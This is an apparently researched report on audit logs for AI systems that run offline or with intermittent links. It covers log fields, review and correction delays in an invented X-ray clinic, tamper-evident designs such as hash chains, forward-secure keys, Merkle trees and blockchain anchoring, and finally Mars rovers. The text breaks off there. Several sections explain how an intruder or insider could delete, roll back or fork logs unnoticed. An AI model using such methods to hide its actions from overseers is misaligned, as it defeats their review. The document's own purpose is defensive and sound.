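# Audit logs for AI systems with intermittent network connections: storage, delayed upload and review

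## What a disconnected AI system records, and when anyone sees it

An AI audit log is a record of what an AI system did, including its inputs, versions and times, that an organisation keeps so that someone else can check the system's work later. When a model runs in a data centre, its log usually reaches a server within seconds, and a reviewer can open it the same minute. Some AI systems have no such connection for hours or weeks, or ever. Many of these are edge devices, which run a model where the data is collected instead of in a distant data centre. Examples include a rover on Mars, a car, and a laptop beside an X-ray machine in a rural clinic. Others are classified computers with no connection to outside networks. The logs stay on the machine until a connection returns or someone carries them out on a disk, so the people meant to oversee these systems learn what happened late or never.

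The developer that made the model, the operator that runs it and the reviewer that checks its records can be three different organizations. A hospital with its own data team may be both operator and reviewer, while the company that trained the model sees none of the records.

An AI system can run offline on modest hardware. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) tested a maternal-health assistant for Nigeria that runs a small language model on an Android phone with 6 GB of memory. It answers without a network, with a median wait of 14.3 seconds. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) ran a question-answering assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, in a software environment with no network access. While such a system is offline, nobody elsewhere can see its answers.

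### What the log contains

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a protocol under which software writes a nine-field record each time a model runs. A header holds the time and an identifier for the event. Other fields name the model and its version, the person or program that called it, and the patient the output concerns. The next fields hold the inputs, the internal artifacts (confidence estimates, retrieved documents, reasoning traces) and the output that a person saw. The last two, for clinical outcomes and user feedback, often cannot be filled in until later, so the software builds each record from several messages that share one identifier. It sends the first message as the model starts, so even a failed run is recorded.

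Some inputs can be too large to copy into the log. A chest X-ray file is roughly 10 to 30 MB, according to a guide to X-ray software from the Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis. For such cases, Noori and colleagues accept a stable reference from which a reviewer can retrieve the original. An operator can add a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's content changes, so the reviewer can check whether the file is still the one the model read. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) warns that model packages, logs and temporary files can fill a small device's storage. If the device deletes an image to make room, the reviewer can no longer use the reference to retrieve it.

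Without the software version and settings, a reviewer can't tell what a logged result such as "abnormal" meant. Software that screens X-rays for tuberculosis, for example, gives each image an abnormality score, and the screening programme sets the threshold above which a patient goes on to a sputum test. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of one product on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, all of whom had a laboratory result. At a threshold of 0.217, the older version correctly cleared 45.8% of the people who tested negative, while the newer version cleared only 23.1%. The newer version caught 270 of the 280 people who tested positive, compared with 253 for the older one, but it would have sent 36.4% more people for testing overall. With the threshold raised to 0.480,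 the newer version performed about the same as the older one had at 0.217.

A log should also record what people did with the output. In a MedLog pilot at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, the software recorded whether a study clinician had handled or ignored each alert about a tetanus patient, and 1,105 of the 3,406 records included the clinician's own notes. Without a record of the response, a reviewer can find a wrong output but can't tell whether anyone relied on it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in AI documentation, requires a similar set of fields: system identifier, time, input reference, output, operator identifier and risk flags. It treats a missing link to the model version as a separate fault.

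Noori and colleagues allow a minimal record of header, model and output in places with little infrastructure. This record takes few resources to keep, and a clinic can use it to count its positive readings. But nobody could use it to rerun a doubtful reading, which is a serious loss for a device that worked unobserved.

These records differ from an engineer's debugging log. When a camera system starts occasionally rejecting good items, *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* recommends checking raw frame dumps, a snapshot of the image processor's settings and counters of dropped frames. These help the engineer find out why the picture went wrong, but they don't show who approved the installed version or whether an operator overruled the system.

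*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes debugging logs from audit evidence by their purpose. Developers use debugging logs during an incident. The format is loose, the programmer decides what to record, and nothing guarantees that the log is complete. Auditors and regulators use audit evidence to reconstruct events, perhaps long afterwards. Tallam wants this evidence to follow one fixed schema, cover every decision, make any alteration detectable, and stay useful when part of it is missing.

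Tallam is writing about office software agents, but that last requirement also fits a disconnected device fairly well. An auditor with only some of the records should still be able to put an outer limit on what the system did, and each further record should tighten that limit. Between uploads a remote reviewer gets no new records, so the limit on what the device has done since the last upload is everything it is able and permitted to do.

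*Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (2026) describes a vehicle system that detects standing water and writes a structured log entry for each frame. Anyone with the files can trace a decision back to its inputs and scores, and replay the stored data to regenerate the results.

### Three kinds of disconnection

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis sort AI deployments into five regimes, which they present as a proposal, not a standard. A C0 system depends on a persistent connection to the cloud. A C1 system runs locally, with the cloud as a fallback. A C2 system works offline and synchronises periodically. A C3 system has no routine two-way connection and takes updates only through controlled channels. A C4 system is air-gapped in the strict sense that it has no physical connection to outside networks, and any transfer is manual and under human control.

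The scheme works well for examining how updates reach an AI system. Oversight also depends on how records leave the system and who receives them. For records, "offline" can refer to three situations that people often confuse.

When the network connection is intermittent, the device stores its records while offline and sends them when the connection returns, which engineers call store-and-forward. Noori and colleagues describe it as an option for clinics with intermittent networks. The Stop TB Partnership describes two commercial X-ray readers that already offered it, calling it hybrid mode. They analyse the image on a local box or laptop and synchronise with a server as soon as the internet is available. Okenla and colleagues also report that their assistant synchronised successfully on reconnection. With this arrangement, a reviewer can count on seeing the records but can't be sure when.

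Another case is a device that never connects. The same X-ray readers have a purely offline mode for places without a network and for sites such as prisons that restrict internet access. In this mode, staff must back up the data by hand. The local machine can store 30,000 to 60,000 images. At 40 X-rays a day, even the lower figure allows a device to run for just over two years before a full disk forces anyone to look at it. Any earlier review depends on someone making the trip to the device.

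The last case is a network whose machines are connected to each other but closed to the developer. The operator's staff could in principle read the logs as they appear. *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports sworn testimony by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, about the US military's use of the company's Claude model. Ramasamy testified that Claude runs in an air-gapped system where Anthropic has no remote access or kill switch and cannot push updates without the Pentagon's knowledge and action. The dispute behind that testimony began when the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

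*Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a similar commercial offer. US agencies can run NVIDIA's open models on their own isolated infrastructure, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. The developer may then be unable to see the records, and may not know the model either, because the agency has changed it.

A closed network and a device that never connects can both fall under C4, but they differ in how easily they can be overseen. On a closed network, prompt review is possible, but the operator may not do it or may not know the model well enough to do it properly. On an isolated device, only someone standing next to the machine can review the records promptly. Oversight also depends on which way data can flow. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis place permanently installed one-way gateways, known as data diodes, in C3. A diode that points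 inward can deliver a new model but lets no records out, while one that points outward could give a reviewer a steady supply of records but no way to send back a fix.

### From event to correction

Delayed oversight can work when an AI system's network connection is intermittent. The steps run in a fixed order. When an event occurs, the system records it locally, then uploads the record the next time it connects. A reviewer then examines the record and decides on any correction, which is sent back to the system.

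When the AI system produces an output, such as a reading of an X-ray, the device immediately writes a record of it. If the disk is full or the power fails at that moment, there may be no record to upload or review. Otherwise, the device stores the record until it has a network connection, then uploads it to a server. The reviewer usually doesn't control when this happens.

Review is separate from uploading and requires a person. The Stop TB Partnership presents synchronisation as a way to back up data and let remote radiologists give a second opinion, but someone still has to request that opinion. The reviewer compares the records with the approved baseline, which is the model version, settings and expected behaviour that the operator tested and accepted before deployment. Departure from the baseline is called drift. It can occur in the software or settings, in the inputs, or in the outputs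 and their accuracy, and each requires a different kind of test. Someone then decides whether to change the model, restore an old setting or stop the device, and that decision has to be sent back to the device.

The delay has two parts. The review gap is the time between an event and its review by someone with authority to act on it. The correction delay is the further time before a fix or stop order reaches the device. The device keeps working throughout both, but it is easy to measure only the review gap because the reviewer can note the date it ends.

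In a report on AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify a system's actions "throughout and after execution". A disconnected device can meet this standard after execution, but not during execution for anyone who is somewhere else.

### An invented clinic

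In this invented example, a clinic's AI X-ray reader makes 40 readings a day and connects to the network every 14 days. Review finishes 3 days after each upload, and a fix can reach the device only at the next connection.

Suppose a system connects every 14 days and a fault starts at a random moment. The records of the fault are uploaded 0 to 14 days later, 7 on average. A reviewer finds the fault 3 days after the upload and prepares a fix immediately, but the link has closed by then, so the fix can't be sent until the next connection, 14 days after the upload.

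| Step | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | day 0 | day 0 |
| Next link, records upload | day 7 | day 14 |
| Review ends with a decision | day 10 | day 17 |
| Following link, fix arrives | day 21 | day 28 |
| Readings made with the fault present | 840 | 1,120 |

For the first faulty reading, the review gap averages 10 days and the correction delay 11. The device took all 840 readings while it was faulty, though some of them may be correct.

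Most of the exposure comes after upload. In the average case, the clinic makes 280 readings before the records are uploaded, 120 during the review, and 440 after the reviewer has decided that the device needs a fix.

A faster review would not reduce the average exposure unless it finished while the link was still open. If the link comes every *T* days and the review takes less than *T*, the average exposure is *T*/2 for the upload plus *T* for the return, or 1.5*T*, however long the review takes. Cutting the review from 3 days to an hour shortens the review gap but lengthens the correction delay by the same amount. A review that takes more than 14 days misses a link and adds another 14 days. A link every 7 days instead of every 14 would halve the average exposure, to 10.5 days and 420 readings.

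Other remedies change the assumptions. An automatic check that ran during the connection and sent the fix back in the same session would reduce the average exposure to 7 days and 280 readings. If the reviewer could instead telephone the clinic and have staff stop using the device, exposure would end when the reviewer decides, after an average of 10 days and 400 readings.

The arithmetic also holds only if the reviewer spots the fault in the first batch. A fault that began the day before the link would affect 40 readings out of 560. The reviewer could easily miss it, which would delay its discovery by another fortnight.

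A software update that arrives over the link takes effect just after the old records have been uploaded, so any fault it introduces runs for the full 28 days before the next upload. The threshold problem that Codlin and colleagues measured is a fault of this type. In their data, the new version at the old threshold flagged 570 more people out of 2,708. At that rate, the invented clinic would send roughly 235 extra people for sputum tests before the corrected threshold arrived, nearly all of them without tuberculosis. This estimate is rough because the Vietnamese data included few people with normal X-rays, and a real clinic would see many.

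### The oversight at stake

Oversight involves several jobs, and delay affects them differently. One is noticing that something is wrong. People on site notice many faults but cannot see others. In another MedLog pilot, at the University Hospital of Bern, software logged every prediction of a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care. Noori and colleagues found in the pooled records that the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the age of the patient's last laboratory result rose from under 2 hours to over 22 hours, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor at the bedside saw a low score and could not tell that it reflected stale data. Earlier tests of the model had suggested that the effect was minor, because they left out the time points where measurements were missing. The uploaded log may be the only way to find such faults, in which case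 they go unnoticed until someone reviews it.

Intervening means acting on a particular output before it does harm. *ComplianceAtlas* says a person can do this by disregarding, overriding or reversing the output, and it counts a system as deficient if any of these options is unavailable within the time the operation allows. For the Nigerian assistant, that time can be very short. Okenla and colleagues require it to answer a report of severe bleeding or a seizure with advice to seek emergency care in person. If it reassures the user instead, a reviewer who reads the exchange two weeks later is too late to intervene. Only the user, or a health worker who is present, can disregard the answer in time. Before deployment, clinicians rated 150 of the assistant's answers and found that 147 met their acceptance criterion. This is a good result, but a few poor answers should still be expected in use.

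Correcting a fault involves fixing the device, which has to wait for a connection, and helping the people already affected by its faulty outputs. A log that arrives late can still help those people a great deal. If each record identifies the patient and the image, the invented clinic can rerun its 840 doubtful readings and call back the people it wrongly cleared. If it kept only the minimal record of header, model and output, it would have to call back everyone, assuming it could find out who they were.

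Establishing responsibility afterwards is the use of logs that tolerates delay best, provided the records survive. Bengio and colleagues divide the work between the developer of an AI agent, who builds logging that captures inputs, actions and outcomes, and the organisation that deploys it, which protects the logs and sets up alerts. Tallam wants each record to list every person and program in the chain of authority under which the system acted. The X-ray thresholds are a good test of whether a log can support such an inquiry. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers have given screening programmes little guidance on how to adjust when a new version comes out. So if a clinic refers hundreds of healthy people for tests, the fault might lie with the company that changed the scoring or with the programme that kept the old threshold. To decide, an investigator would need to know which version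 was running on which day, what the threshold was, and who had approved the combination.

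## Keeping records that cannot be altered unnoticed: three logging designs

The hypothetical clinic's machine can accumulate up to 560 X-ray readings before it next connects to the network. During that time, the people who might later have to explain a bad reading can access the log. A technician could change the logged threshold, an intruder could remove the traces of a break-in, or a failing disk could corrupt the records. If a reviewer can't tell whether any of this happened, the log is poor evidence of who was responsible.

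*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) explains that cryptography can't prevent such changes. Preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot erase entries, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. A cryptographic log only makes deletion detectable, and only if the machine eventually communicates with a trusted one. No method can protect entries made after an attacker has taken over the machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. A machine with a constant, reliable connection could avoid most of the problem by uploading each entry immediately, so the technique is meant for machines like the clinic's, which connect only now and then.

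Two logging designs from the late 1990s, one by Schneier and Kelsey and one by the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, protect old entries from someone who takes over the machine. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, from August 2026, is mainly about writing a record to disk before the system acts. Agent Flight Recorder, from September 2026, lets outsiders check a log without trusting the organisation that kept it. The two newer designs use standard cryptography, as both papers state. Their contribution is to adapt it to AI systems and measure the overhead.

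### Linking each record to the one before

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns data of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint. In a hash chain, the device computes each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the record in position i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. The clinic's last fingerprint, h₅₆₀, therefore depends on all 560 records and their order. If someone changes the threshold in record 200, a reviewer who recomputes the chain gets an h₂₀₀ that differs from the stored one.

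The device has to encode identical records identically. If one program stores a threshold as 0.480 and another as 0.48, the fingerprints differ even though the value is the same. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this with a data format that fixes the order of the fields and the encoding of numbers.

Someone who changes record 200 can also recompute every fingerprint from h₂₀₀ to h₅₆₀ almost instantly, so a bare chain will still be valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for AI agents, notes that a rewrite of the whole table in its own audit chain can be detected only by checking against a fingerprint stored elsewhere. A chain on its own can therefore reveal accidents and careless edits, but detecting changes by someone who controls the machine also requires a secret that this person doesn't have or a fingerprint they can't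 reach.

### Keys that the device destroys

The secret is usually a key for a message authentication code, a short tag that only a holder of the key can compute. The device tags every entry, and a server that shares the key checks the tags after upload. But because the key is stored on the device, anyone who takes over the device also gets the key and can put valid tags on an altered history.

In the late 1990s cryptographers solved this by having the device replace its key after every entry and erase the old one. Schneier and Kelsey's version works as follows:

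Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁, Cᵢ, Wᵢ)

Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, Yᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aᵢ)

Cᵢ is the encrypted record and Wᵢ is its type, so the Yᵢ values form a hash chain as before. Zᵢ is the tag on Yᵢ, made with the key Aᵢ. The device then hashes Aᵢ to get the next key and destroys Aᵢ. Reversing the hash is infeasible, so the old keys cannot be recovered from the new one. The server has A₀ from the start of the log and can compute every later key.

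Suppose an intruder takes over the clinic's machine just after record 560 and finds key A₅₆₁. The intruder can write false entries from 561 onwards, but can't change record 200 unnoticed, because that requires a new tag Z₂₀₀ computed with A₂₀₀, which the device destroyed days ago. Schneier and Kelsey note one small weakness, which is that an intruder who arrives after the device has written an entry but before it has replaced the key can still forge that entry.

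Cryptographers call this property forward security. Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) treated it generally, with definitions and proofs, in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*. They start with a generator of random-looking bits whose earlier output stays safe even if its current state leaks. They use it to build message tags and encryption with the same protection, and apply the tags to access logs. According to TII's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs*, the Ghaf platform uses this idea to protect its logs. It seals them at intervals with an evolving key, destroys the old key states, and checks the chain every hour and at every boot.

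Schneier and Kelsey also considered machines with hardly any connection. The device and the server have to exchange messages when a log starts, but a courier can carry these on disks, or someone can read roughly 22 digits aloud over the telephone. The scheme can also limit what a reviewer sees. Each record's encryption key depends on the record's type, so the server can, for example, give a radiologist the keys to the readings only. The radiologist can read those records but can't alter them unnoticed.

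The clinic's server should check all 560 tags after the upload, because checking only the last one can miss tampering. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, describe an attack on a log that someone inspects before its upload. An intruder who arrives after record 400 could alter record 300 and recompute the chain from there. The tags on records 300 to 400 would then be wrong, but the intruder could use the stolen key to make correct tags from record 401 onwards. An inspector who copied the log at record 450 and had the server check only the last tag would not detect the change.

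Ma and Tsudik estimate that each entry needs at least 512 bits for its fingerprint and tag, which they consider too much for sensors and medical implants. For the clinic, this adds up to about 36 kilobytes per link, far less than a single X-ray image.

The problem is harder when the parties distrust one another, because anyone who has A₀ can produce the whole log, including its tags. If the clinic and the software's developer are in a dispute, a log that passes verification with the server's key won't convince a developer who suspects the server's owner. They need evidence that neither side could have produced alone.

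### Proving one record without handing over the rest

A Merkle tree reduces a batch of records to one fingerprint in a way that lets a device prove a single record cheaply. The device hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint, the root, remains:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

In a tree of eight records, numbered 0 to 7, the proof that record 0 belongs to the tree consists of the hash of record 1, the hash covering records 2 and 3, and the hash covering records 4 to 7. A reviewer hashes record 0, combines the result with each of these three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. If record 0 has changed, the two will not match.

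For n records, the proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. The clinic's 560 records fall between 2⁹ (512) and 2¹⁰ (1,024), so a proof takes at most 10 hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. Proofs take more space once software writes them to a file. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, measured proofs of 14 hashes for a log of 10,000 records. The hashes alone take 448 bytes, but the written proofs averaged 1,006 bytes. Their program used less than 5 MB of memory with 100,000 records, which would suit a small device, although they ran it on a workstation with synthetic logs.

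If one patient complains, the clinic can give an investigator that patient's record and ten hashes without disclosing the other 559 patients' records. The hashes can still reveal a record that has only a few possible contents, because someone can hash each possibility and see which one matches. The device should therefore mix a random value into every record.

The tree has the same weakness as the bare chain. Someone who can rewrite the records can also build a new tree, unless the root is stored somewhere they can't change it.

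### The missing last day

Now suppose someone deletes the clinic's last 40 records, a full day's readings. The remaining 520 still form a valid chain. Every fingerprint matches, the record numbers run from 1 to 520 without a gap, and every tag is genuine. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge in *PerceptFence* that the audit chain in their filter for screen-sharing assistants has this weakness. The chain reveals changes to the entries that remain, but not that entries are missing from the end. Ma and Tsudik point out that an intruder would want to delete the newest entries, since those were made just before the break-in.

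Schneier and Kelsey expected the server to detect deletions at the next contact. They also had the device write a closing record and destroy its key when a log ends, so that nobody could later fake an earlier ending. Ma and Tsudik object that the server can detect missing final entries only if it has a count of how many to expect. A log still in use has no closing record, and neither does one cut off by a power failure. Blass and Noubir (2017), in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, describe an attack that exploits this. The intruder deletes the newest entries and then crashes the machine to make it look as though the power failed. In a clinic with unreliable electricity, this would raise little suspicion.

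A counter is the simplest remedy. The device adds one to it for every record and stores it where someone editing the log can't reset it. If the counter is at 560 and the log ends at record 520, 40 records are missing. The record numbers inside the log can't serve this purpose, because deleting the records also deletes their numbers.

The device can also write a heartbeat, an entry made at regular intervals even when nothing has happened. One an hour would add 336 entries per fortnight, and the missing day would show up as 24 hours without entries. A power cut would leave the same gap, so the reviewer would still have to ask the clinic what happened. Ma and Tsudik argue that logging at a fixed rate keeps a machine from making full use of its processor and storage. This matters for a busy server, but hardly for a machine that makes 40 readings a day.

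Their own remedy is to combine each entry's tag into a single running tag and erase the individual ones. To pass off the 520 records as a complete log, an intruder would need the running tag from just after record 520, which the device no longer has. The drawback is that a single damaged record makes the check fail for the whole log, which matters a lot on a cheap disk. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists the ability to verify undamaged entries despite damaged ones as a separate requirement.

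Blass and Noubir scattered encrypted entries across the log file in a secret order. An intruder can then delete entries only at random, whereas a real crash loses the most recent ones, so a reviewer who can reconstruct the order can distinguish tampering from a crash. In *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) showed that an insider who can look at the file after every entry can defeat this design. The insider compares successive versions to learn where each new entry went and can then restore the file to an earlier state.

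Avizheh and colleagues also showed that a secret shared with the reviewer isn't enough to stop such an insider. The device also needs a small protected memory, which in practice means secure hardware. Their scheme keeps two keys in this memory, replacing one at every entry and the other at random intervals. This lowers the insider's chance of rolling back the log unnoticed but doesn't eliminate it. The scheme ran on a Raspberry Pi, so it doesn't require a powerful device.

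### Anchoring and Agent Flight Recorder

Anchoring means depositing a log's latest fingerprint with an outside party. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that two different sequences of records can end in the same fingerprint only if someone has found two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible for SHA-256. If the outside party holds h₅₆₀, the fingerprint after record 560, a log that stops at record 520 can't match it.

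*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to deposit a fingerprint, including a timestamping service, a public transparency log and a blockchain. It also warns that a log inside the operator's own domain still requires trust in the operator. For example, a server at the clinic's head office would guard against tampering by a technician but not by the clinic itself.

Anchoring needs a connection, and the clinic has none for most of the fortnight. Each time the clinic connects, it deposits a fingerprint that protects every record made up to that point. By the next connection, as many as 560 new records have no outside protection.

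Two of Schneier and Kelsey's ideas could reduce the exposure. They proposed reading a shortened fingerprint over the telephone when a log starts. If clinic staff did the same with the current chain value every evening, at most one day's records would be unanchored. They also had machines record each other's chain values in their own logs. If the X-ray computer did this with another machine in the building, anyone trying to rewrite the log unnoticed would have to tamper with both machines.

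Agent Flight Recorder was designed around anchoring. It records the actions of AI agents, programs that run commands, query databases and pass tasks to one another. For each action, it stores what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved it, what ran and what changed, along with the information, software and delegated authority the action relied on. It leaves out the model's reasoning because Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it too unstable between models to serve as evidence, and they note that providers may forbid recording it.

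The software gathers actions into batches called epochs, normally of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then links each root Mₜ to the previous epoch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Only Rₜ and a pointer to its predecessor go onto a public blockchain. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next one no longer links to anything.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a Python prototype on a single Apple computer, mostly with made-up sequences of up to 10,000 actions. They tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two, and checked how often each level of protection revealed it:

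| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an action | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an action | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two actions | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two rival versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed one position in ten, the last action, because no later entry depended on it. The Merkle tree covered that position, but the test conditions favored it because the 10,000 actions filled exactly 100 epochs, which put the last action under a finished root. The clinic's 560 records would fill five epochs and leave 60 records in an unfinished one. Deleting the last 40 would not change any finished root. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting missing final records after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

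The last row of the table is the best argument for anchoring. An operator could keep two versions of a log, each internally valid, and show one to the regulator and the other to the developer. Checking either version on its own would not reveal the deception, but only one can match the anchored root.

The overhead is low. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per action, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, so it added about 27, although the abstract describes the whole 48 as added time. About one action in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it completed an epoch and the software had to prepare an anchor. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per action. Results were similar on real records from a coding agent, though these covered only 38 actions.

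Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 actions costs $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, based on measured computation and assumed prices. At the cheaper rate, the clinic would pay less than two cents per link. In their model, with one action a second, an epoch of 100 actions leaves 100 seconds of activity unanchored. The clinic's activity can stay unanchored for up to 14 days, however small it makes the epochs.

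Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test recovery after a crash. They note that if the stored contents are lost and no copy exists elsewhere, the anchor proves only that a log existed. They also list two risks that are hard to tell apart on an intermittent link: the system keeps running without anchoring when it can't reach the blockchain, and a dishonest operator can delay anchoring on purpose. They suggest that an outsider monitor how regularly the anchors arrive. For the clinic, this outsider would also need independent evidence of when the connection was down.

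### On disk before the system acts

These designs work only if the record reached the disk. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory briefly before writing it to disk. If the power fails during that time, the record is lost, and the chain left on the disk is shorter but still valid.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which checks requests to an AI system against a policy, records each decision and returns a signed receipt. The design centres on when the software returns that receipt. A system that reports its decision before the record is safely stored can't guarantee that the record will survive a crash, and Beshane argues that no background process or cryptographic proof can change that. Operators therefore have to choose between a buffered mode, which returns the receipt quickly and marks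 the record as not yet durable, and two synchronised modes, which wait for the operating system to confirm that the data are on the disk before returning it.

A receipt also lets its holder demand the matching record later. If the clinic printed a receipt on each patient's report, the patient with reading 545 could prove that a log ending at 520 was incomplete.

Beshane timed the software on an Apple M4 Pro computer, running 1,000 requests 20 times for each setting. With four parallel workers and 2,048-byte prompts, checking the policy alone took about a microsecond. Buffered records took 142 microseconds and allowed 27,193 requests a second. Synchronised records took 16 milliseconds and allowed about 242, roughly 112 times fewer. Adding workers only made each request wait longer, because the software writes one record at a time to keep them in order.

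A delay of 16 milliseconds is negligible for the clinic at 40 readings a day. The same delay could be a constraint for a vehicle that logs every frame from several cameras, particularly if its storage is slower than an M4 Pro's.

After a restart, RuntimeGuard-AI V2 discards a half-written final record, verifies the rest and rejects the log if any complete record is damaged or missing from the sequence. Opening and sorting 100,000 records took just under a second, and opening 1,000 took 6.8 milliseconds. In remote places, this strictness means that one damaged record could put the system out of action until someone comes to repair it.

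Beshane measured time but not storage, and tested one simple text-matching policy without a real model. The guarantee also depends on the disk doing what it reports. The software does not protect against someone replacing the whole log directory with an older valid copy, which has the same effect as cutting 560 records to 520. Nor does it protect against an administrator who replaces the code, keys and logs together. Beshane rebuilt the system because an earlier version's published prototype did not reproduce its claimed performance.

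Neither this test nor the one of Agent Flight Recorder involved breaking parts of the system while it ran. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, did this with Oathpost, a service that decides whether an AI agent's action may go ahead and stores each decision before answering. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision a client received was in the log. In a comparison run five times, the database confirmed records before they were safely on disk, and crashes lost seven decisions that clients had already received, yet all the chains still verified.

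A record stored in advance shows that the system made a decision, but not that anything happened as a result. In Shaw's test, 287 requests left a record although the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting. The clinic's device would need another entry to show that a reading appeared on the screen.

### When the disk is full

Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the disk would never fill up. If a device might go months without a visit, somebody has to decide beforehand what happens when its disk is full.

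Stopping when a record can't be written protects the evidence best. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 accepts no further requests after a failed write, and Oathpost gives no decision that it can't record. A setting then determines whether the action goes ahead. Shaw describes a strict setting, where the software refuses the action, and a permissive one, where it lets the action proceed and stores a marker that a decision is missing. Stopping may be acceptable for an AI system that reads X-rays if a radiologist can take over. A vehicle at speed can't shut down its system just because the log is full, so it needs the permissive setting and some disk space reserved for the markers.

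Overwriting the oldest records keeps the device running and does no harm if a server already has copies of them. Otherwise, it destroys evidence, and an intruder can exploit this by flooding the log with trivial entries until the revealing ones are overwritten. Because overwriting removes the start of the chain, the reviewer also needs a trusted copy of the fingerprint from just before the first surviving record.

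Summarising old entries is often the best compromise. *aiAuthZ* describes a log that clears the contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints and the decisions made. The chain can still be verified, and the log records the clearing as a new entry. For the clinic, most of the space saved would come from deleting images. At 10 to 30 MB each, 560 images take up 5.6 to 16.8 GB, while 560 log entries of the size used by Agent Flight Recorder take up less than 0.3 MB. The clinic could delete images that the server has confirmed receiving and keep every log entry.

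### A perfect record of the wrong thing

A log can pass all these checks and still mislead a reviewer, because the software records only the events that pass through it. If clinic staff open an image in a second program, or a technician runs the model in a test mode that bypasses the recorder, the log will have no entry for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that secure hardware could one day certify that an unmodified recorder was running, which would make the recorder harder to bypass but not impossible.

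The entries can also be false from the start. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 doesn't verify the model's identity, the user's identity or the time. It records what the calling program supplies, and its signature proves only that someone with the right key signed the record, not that the model ran. If a technician installs a new version of the X-ray software and the settings file still lists the old one, the chain will preserve the wrong version number. A reviewer trying to explain a jump in referrals would then rule out the software change that caused it. Deliberate deception is worse. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an intruder could leave the old entries alone and keep adding plausible new ones, or fake the signs of an attack hours after the real one.

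Finding such problems takes evidence from outside the log. A reviewer could rerun some stored images on the version named in the log and see whether the scores match the logged ones. The reviewer could also compare the number of readings in the log with the X-ray machine's own count of exposures, if it keeps one. If the machine had taken 575 images in a fortnight and the log had 560 readings, the clinic would have to account for the other 15.

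## Sending records home over a scheduled link: the Mars rovers

A log that nobody has tampered with still has to reach the reviewer. NASA's Curiosity rover has worked on Mars since 2012 and its Perseverance rover since 2021. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and runs both, designed them to work with delayed communication. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody can steer a rover in real time. The team sends a plan for one or more Martian days, called sols, and learns afterwards what happened. Carsten (2024), in *Flight Software Case Study*, points out that nobody is beside the rover to watch it, so the team has only the records it transmits.

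### What the rovers decide alone

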